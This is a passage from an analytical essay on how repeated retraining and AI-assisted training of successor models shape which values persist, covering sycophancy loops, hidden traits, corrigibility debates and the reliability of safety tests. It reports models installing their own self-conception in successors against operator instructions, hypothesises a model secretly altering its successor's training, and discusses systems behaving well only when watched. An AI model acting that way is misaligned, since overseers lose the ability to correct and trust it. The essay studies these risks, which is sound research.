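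2. Copying: retraining reproduces the distribution of the training data. If 70% of the replies to bad plans in the data are candid, the next model is 70% candid.

Both premises fail in some cases, but together they imply a definite answer about whose values last. The objections are easier to judge against that answer.

### Whose values last?

| What the next model trains on | Whose values last |
|---|---|
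| Only the latest model's output | The first model's, apart from random drift |
| That output plus a steady share of outside data | The outside source's, including its errors |
| Output filtered by an independent selector | The selector's, within what the first model could produce |
| Output filtered by a selector that the model influences | It depends on the start, and a small early lead may decide |

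Without outside data, later models stay as candid or as cruel as the first, apart from random changes. If each round's training data includes 100 examples about bad business plans, a model that starts out responding candidly to such plans 90% of the time will typically have drifted about 14 percentage points from that rate after 25 rounds.

If retraining keeps adding fresh text from a steady outside source, the model ends up with that source's values. For example, if people in the fresh text flatter each other 30% of the time, the model ends up flattering people 30% of the time too.

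This result assumes that the source of human data stays independent of the model, which *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) questions. Models shape how people behave before anyone records that behaviour as human data. Filtering out generated text or commissioning new human text keeps model outputs out of the training set, but doesn't make the human writers independent of models again.

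The size of this effect depends on two rates. Suppose people are candid 80% of the time and the first model 20%. A tenth of each round's data is fresh, and in each round people move 2% of the way towards the model's habits. Model and people then converge to

(0.1 × 80% + 0.02 × 20%) / (0.1 + 0.02) = 70%.

If only 2% of the data is fresh, they meet halfway, at 50%. The outside source still has most of the influence when fresh data enters the loop faster than people change. Text from before language models remains independent, but it can't show what people think about questions that arose later.

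When a selector filters the outputs used for retraining, the model moves towards whatever the selector keeps, as the filtered loops of Yi and colleagues moved towards the verifier's estimate. For an assistant, the selector is often a user pressing a button, so retraining moves the model towards what users like in the moment, which may differ from what they would want from an adviser if they thought about it.

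If the model influences the selector, retraining can lead to several different fixed points. Suppose a model judges its own answers and favours the kind it gives more often, so that the reward advantage of candid answers equals their share minus the share of flattering ones. After five rounds, a model that starts out 60% candid is 93% candid, and one that starts at 40% is 7% candid. Such a judge is plausible. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) cites evidence that language models prefer text written by language models to text written by people.

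### Values that the training data doesn't show

The behaviour premise may not hold in contexts that never occur in the training data. For example, a model might discover that it can alter its successor's training without anyone noticing. Ordinary conversations contain nothing like this. Hardt's result for language models requires every relevant context to stay in the data. If one is missing, a fixed point doesn't determine how the model behaves there, so two models can agree in every trained context and still differ in that one.

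Testing has the same gap. If 3,000 sampled conversations contain no harmful act, the rate of such acts in conversations of that kind is probably below one in a thousand. That limit doesn't apply to kinds of conversation missing from the sample.

Jeremy Gillen (2025), in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, compares this to building a cargo ship that can be tested only on a lake. Leaks and drag show up on the lake and are easy to fix. Whether the ship survives an ocean storm after ten years of wear depends on how well the builder understands the difference between lake and ocean. The storm stands for an AI system's situation after it has run large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about its own motives.

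The same outputs can also come from different aims. Two models may both refuse to help falsify accounts, one because fraud hurts people and the other because it expects to get caught. Their transcripts look alike as long as both expect someone to check. A successor trained on either set learns from the same refusals, which don't determine its reason for refusing.

Data can also carry tendencies that a reader can't see. In some experiments, a teacher model's liking for cats passed to a student model through lists of numbers. Qureshi, summarising this work, notes that removing a teacher's visibly bad outputs may not be enough, because a trait could stay hidden in the student until something triggers it.

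These objections do not undermine the four results as claims about behaviour in contexts that the data covers, which include most of what users encounter. But the results do not support concluding that a model's aims have settled because its behaviour has.

### When training doesn't copy

The assumption that each model copies the previous one is an idealisation, since many planted traits faded. When each round restarts from the same base model, that base model also introduces influences that nobody put into the data.

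Training may also exaggerate the biases in the data. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* argues that it does, because studies typically find stronger biases in models than in the people who wrote the data. It adds that many biases seem to grow with each new generation of models. However, developers change much else between generations, so that trend is weak evidence about the effect of retraining.

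Even mild exaggeration matters when most of the data is synthetic. Suppose human text leans one percentage point towards one side of an issue, and each round of training increases any lean in its data by 10%. If m is the model's lean and λ the synthetic share, the loop settles where

m = 1.1 × ((1 − λ) × 1 + λ·m).

At λ = 0.5, the fixed point is a lean of 1.2 points, close to the human lean. At λ = 0.9 it is 11 points, but a model that starts with the human lean reaches only about 2 points after ten rounds. Above about λ = 0.91, the lean grows until something else stops it.

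So the outside source still determines the direction of the lean, but not its size. A developer who knows only that the human data is nearly balanced can't conclude that the model will be. The population formula also can't predict how a network generalizes to new contexts, which may matter more for values than any error in the contexts it trained on.

### Stable, endorsed and correct values

Even if both premises held, a fixed point would show only that a model's values survive retraining. It would not show that the model would keep those values after examining them, and even if it did keep them, they could still be incorrect.

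The Flatterer trains mostly on answers that users chose to keep, and users mildly prefer praise. In the two-answer example with selection, a reward advantage of 0.5 and a synthetic share of 0.9 raised one answer from 10% to a stable 78%. If that answer is flattery, the Flatterer ends up flattering users 78% of the time. But when asked in the abstract what a good adviser does, it answers that a good adviser points out serious flaws. It would disapprove of its own record if it compared the two.

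The Partisan is a model that trains on a steady supply of writing from one political movement. Retraining leaves it unchanged. Reflection does too, because the model learned its standards for judging arguments from the same writing. If the movement is wrong about who deserves legal rights, the model is wrong too, and more reflection won't correct the error.

The Apprentice trains on corrections from reviewers who still disagree about questions such as how much animal suffering matters. Its answers change from round to round. Its values favor this process, though not every answer the process has produced.

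| | Unchanged by retraining | Kept after reflection | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flatterer | Yes | No | No |
| Partisan | Yes | Yes | No |
| Apprentice | No | The process yes, each answer not necessarily | Only as far as its reviewers are right |

The last column depends on there being correct values. Someone who doubts this could use what people would want after careful thought as the standard instead, and the Partisan would probably still fail.

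Reflection can move a model away from its trained behaviour. It might make the Flatterer candid, or it might lead an obedient model to decide that it obeyed only out of habit. Gillen worries about the second possibility, because a habit can keep behaviour acceptable in every test and then stop working once the system examines whether it endorses the habit. He expects such changes to happen quickly, since a reasoner who notices that a habit works against its goals has little reason to delay dropping it.

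Commenters on Gillen's essay disagreed about the speed. One pointed out that people often keep habits for years after they stop endorsing them, and that people usually leave a religion in stages, which gives others time to notice. Gillen agreed that the religious comparison was decent, with the developers in the role of the pastor. But he still thought that a very capable system could change itself more easily than a person can, and would have more at stake.

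### A settled model is weak evidence of a good one

Nearly every loop with a steady source or selector settles, whether the source is wise or prejudiced. Suppose that 95% of loops with good sources settle, and 90% of loops with bad ones. Someone who considers good and bad sources equally likely and then sees a loop settle should raise the probability of a good source from 50% to about 51%.

Starting the loop from several different models shows whether the starting model affects the final values. If the models all end up with the same values, the source or selector determines them, and the developer can examine it directly. If they end up with different values, the developer has to justify the choice of starting model.

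Stability also makes errors harder to remove. Suppose the developer notices the Flatterer's habit and cuts flattery from 78% to 10% with one round of corrective training. If users go on choosing as before, flattery is back at 45% after five rounds and 71% after ten. The loop undoes the correction just as it would undo a disturbance to a good tendency. Removing the users' preference from the selection works better, though slowly. Flattery falls from 78% to 18% in 20 rounds and keeps falling. In a loop without a selector or outside data, the one-off correction would have lasted.

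People may also become less likely to attempt a repair. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes a "trust trap" in a model of users and a personalised assistant. Because the assistant matches a user's preferences closely, the user trusts it and relies on it more. This gives the assistant more influence, which then holds the user to the preferences it learned earlier. Users must notice that something is wrong before they can override an assistant, and both flattery and excessive trust make them less likely to notice. This is a small-scale version of the lock-in that Qiu and colleagues fear for whole populations.

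A model that keeps changing is not necessarily a problem, because a good model has to change when norms do. If people's views on some question shift by one point per round and a tenth of the data is fresh, the model follows ten points behind. With no fresh data, the model stays where it is and the gap keeps growing. Hardt proves that when every round shrinks old deviations by at least some fixed factor, the influence of the first model dies out even if the environment never stops changing. In that case there may be no fixed point, because the target the model follows keeps moving.

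A change in a model's values during repeated retraining can equally mean that the model is losing them by chance or that its latest users have shifted them. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what is causing the change.

### Models that help to train their successors

A model that works on its successor can influence the training data, the selector and the training method at the same time. Developers have begun to use models this way. In August 2026, Anthropic described agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 that each try to fix one alignment failure in another model. An agent searches the literature, proposes a method, trains the target model for about 30 minutes and tries again. Across ten kinds of failure, the best methods significantly reduced the targeted one.

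Anthropic doesn't allow methods that copy behaviour from the helper or from a stronger model. This blocks the most direct way for the helper's tendencies to reach the target, although the helper still chooses the method. *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, from the publication Transformer, reports that AI companies have effectively admitted they will have to hand safety work to AI once AI can improve itself.

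The hopeful reading goes back to Paul Christiano's *Corrigibility* (2017). A corrigible system, in his broad sense, helps people find and fix its mistakes, keeps them informed and leaves them in control.

1. In general, an agent prefers to build successors that share its own preferences. If it has a distorted version of its overseer's preferences, the distortion persists, or grows when each successor fails to pass its values on exactly.
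2. A corrigible agent prefers successors that share the overseer's preferences, even where it is unsure what they are. It knows at least that the overseer would want its picture of them to improve.
3. Each generation therefore reduces the distortion it inherited. A whole neighbourhood of slightly wrong starting points leads to the same acceptable region, which Christiano calls a broad basin of attraction.

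In the linear loop, an ordinary agent passes on its deviation with *b* = 1 or more, and a corrigible one with *b* below 1. Christiano compares the first to walking along a balance beam and the second to walking along the bottom of a ravine. A corrigible agent needs only a rough knowledge of people to begin, because it can easily predict that they don't want it to lie to them or resist being turned off. Christiano grants that some small changes could still push a system out of the basin, and that corrigibility learned from examples might fail in unfamiliar situations.

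Wei Dai (2022), in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, replies that the overseer may be distorted too. People overrate the moral ideas of their own time, admire certainty and choose advisers who agree with them. A corrigible system would move faithfully towards these people's preferences. A good outcome also requires a basin around correct human values that draws in the people and the system together. If such a basin exists, it would also help other approaches to alignment, so it doesn't specifically favour corrigibility.

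One commenter guessed that the basin is wide in some directions and narrow in others, so that people could reach good values if they were careful enough. Another described how the process could go wrong without deception. The system helps build the society in which the next generation grows up, and that generation then corrects the system. Each step looks reasonable to the people alive at the time, and the end state is stable because nobody in it objects, yet people today might find it appalling. *The limits of corrigibility*, another reply to Christiano, argues that beyond simple examples, strong corrigibility requires working out what human values are, and more so as the system's decisions become more powerful and long-term.

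A commenter defended Christiano by arguing that corrigibility at least avoids locking in a wrong guess about values. Dai thought the risk of lock-in remained high because the overseer's bad habits of judgement would steer the process. A system that tried to learn human values directly might even be safer in this respect, since people could examine what it had learned and see that it wasn't good enough.

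Gillen objects that developers can fix the faults they see, and others that a cooperative system points out, but faults that appear only in new situations will remain. Adding training examples against a bad behaviour may remove its cause or may only teach the system to pass the test. Gillen accepts that each fault found improves the odds somewhat. He describes one good outcome, in which engineers or their AI assistants recognise the limits of testing and stop until they can build systems whose goals people can inspect.

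In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) worry about a plan in which each generation of agents does the research meant to show that the next one is safe, even if no model has hidden aims. It is hard to judge what such research proves, and human reviewers make systematic mistakes. Training for human approval removes the errors that reviewers catch and leaves those they miss. Because the agents share weights, data and methods, their errors also tend to coincide.

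Shared errors can make a set of safety tests much less reliable. Suppose a dangerous model passes each of five tests 10% of the time. If the tests are independent, it passes all five once in 100,000 cases. But if all five rest on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and a false assumption makes every test useless, the chance that it passes them all is at least 5%. Bowkis and colleagues add that other sciences correct such mistakes by trying again, but a developer who wrongly trusts a powerful system may not get another try. They acknowledge that many errors in current models' research are fairly easy to catch.

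The two readings differ mainly over r, the chance that a later generation finds and removes a flaw it inherited. Let q be the chance that a hand-over from one generation to the next introduces a serious undetected flaw. In the long run, a fraction q/(q + r) of generations has the flaw. If q = 2% and r = 50%, that is about 4%. If q = 2% and r = 0, the chance that a generation has the flaw is 18% after ten hand-overs and approaches 100% with more. Christiano's argument amounts to the claim that corrigible systems make r large. Gillen, and Bowkis and colleagues, argue that r is close to zero for the flaws that survive testing.

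*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) bears on whether current models have the disposition that Christiano relies on. In one scenario, a model decided how much of its successor's training data should express each of several self-conceptions, or views about what the model is. Responses that raised the share of one self-conception raised the model's own in 74% to 99% of cases. In another scenario, models chose to train a successor to identify with them only when it could count as their continuation. About half the time, they made it their continuation against the operator's instruction.

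These models favoured themselves over the overseer's stated wish half the time, which is evidence against assuming corrigibility by default. A developer can withhold this choice, as Anthropic's ban on copying the helper's behaviour partly does. The paper concerns a model's view of itself, so it doesn't show that models would install their opinions on other matters as readily.

Mathematical guarantees exist only for simpler cases. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes formal results on agents that preserve their goals while modifying themselves, but these results are conditional and concern idealised agents. If a generation revises the procedure that selects its successors, developers must recheck any earlier guarantee, because the retraining map has changed and a fixed point of the old map need not be a fixed point of the new one.
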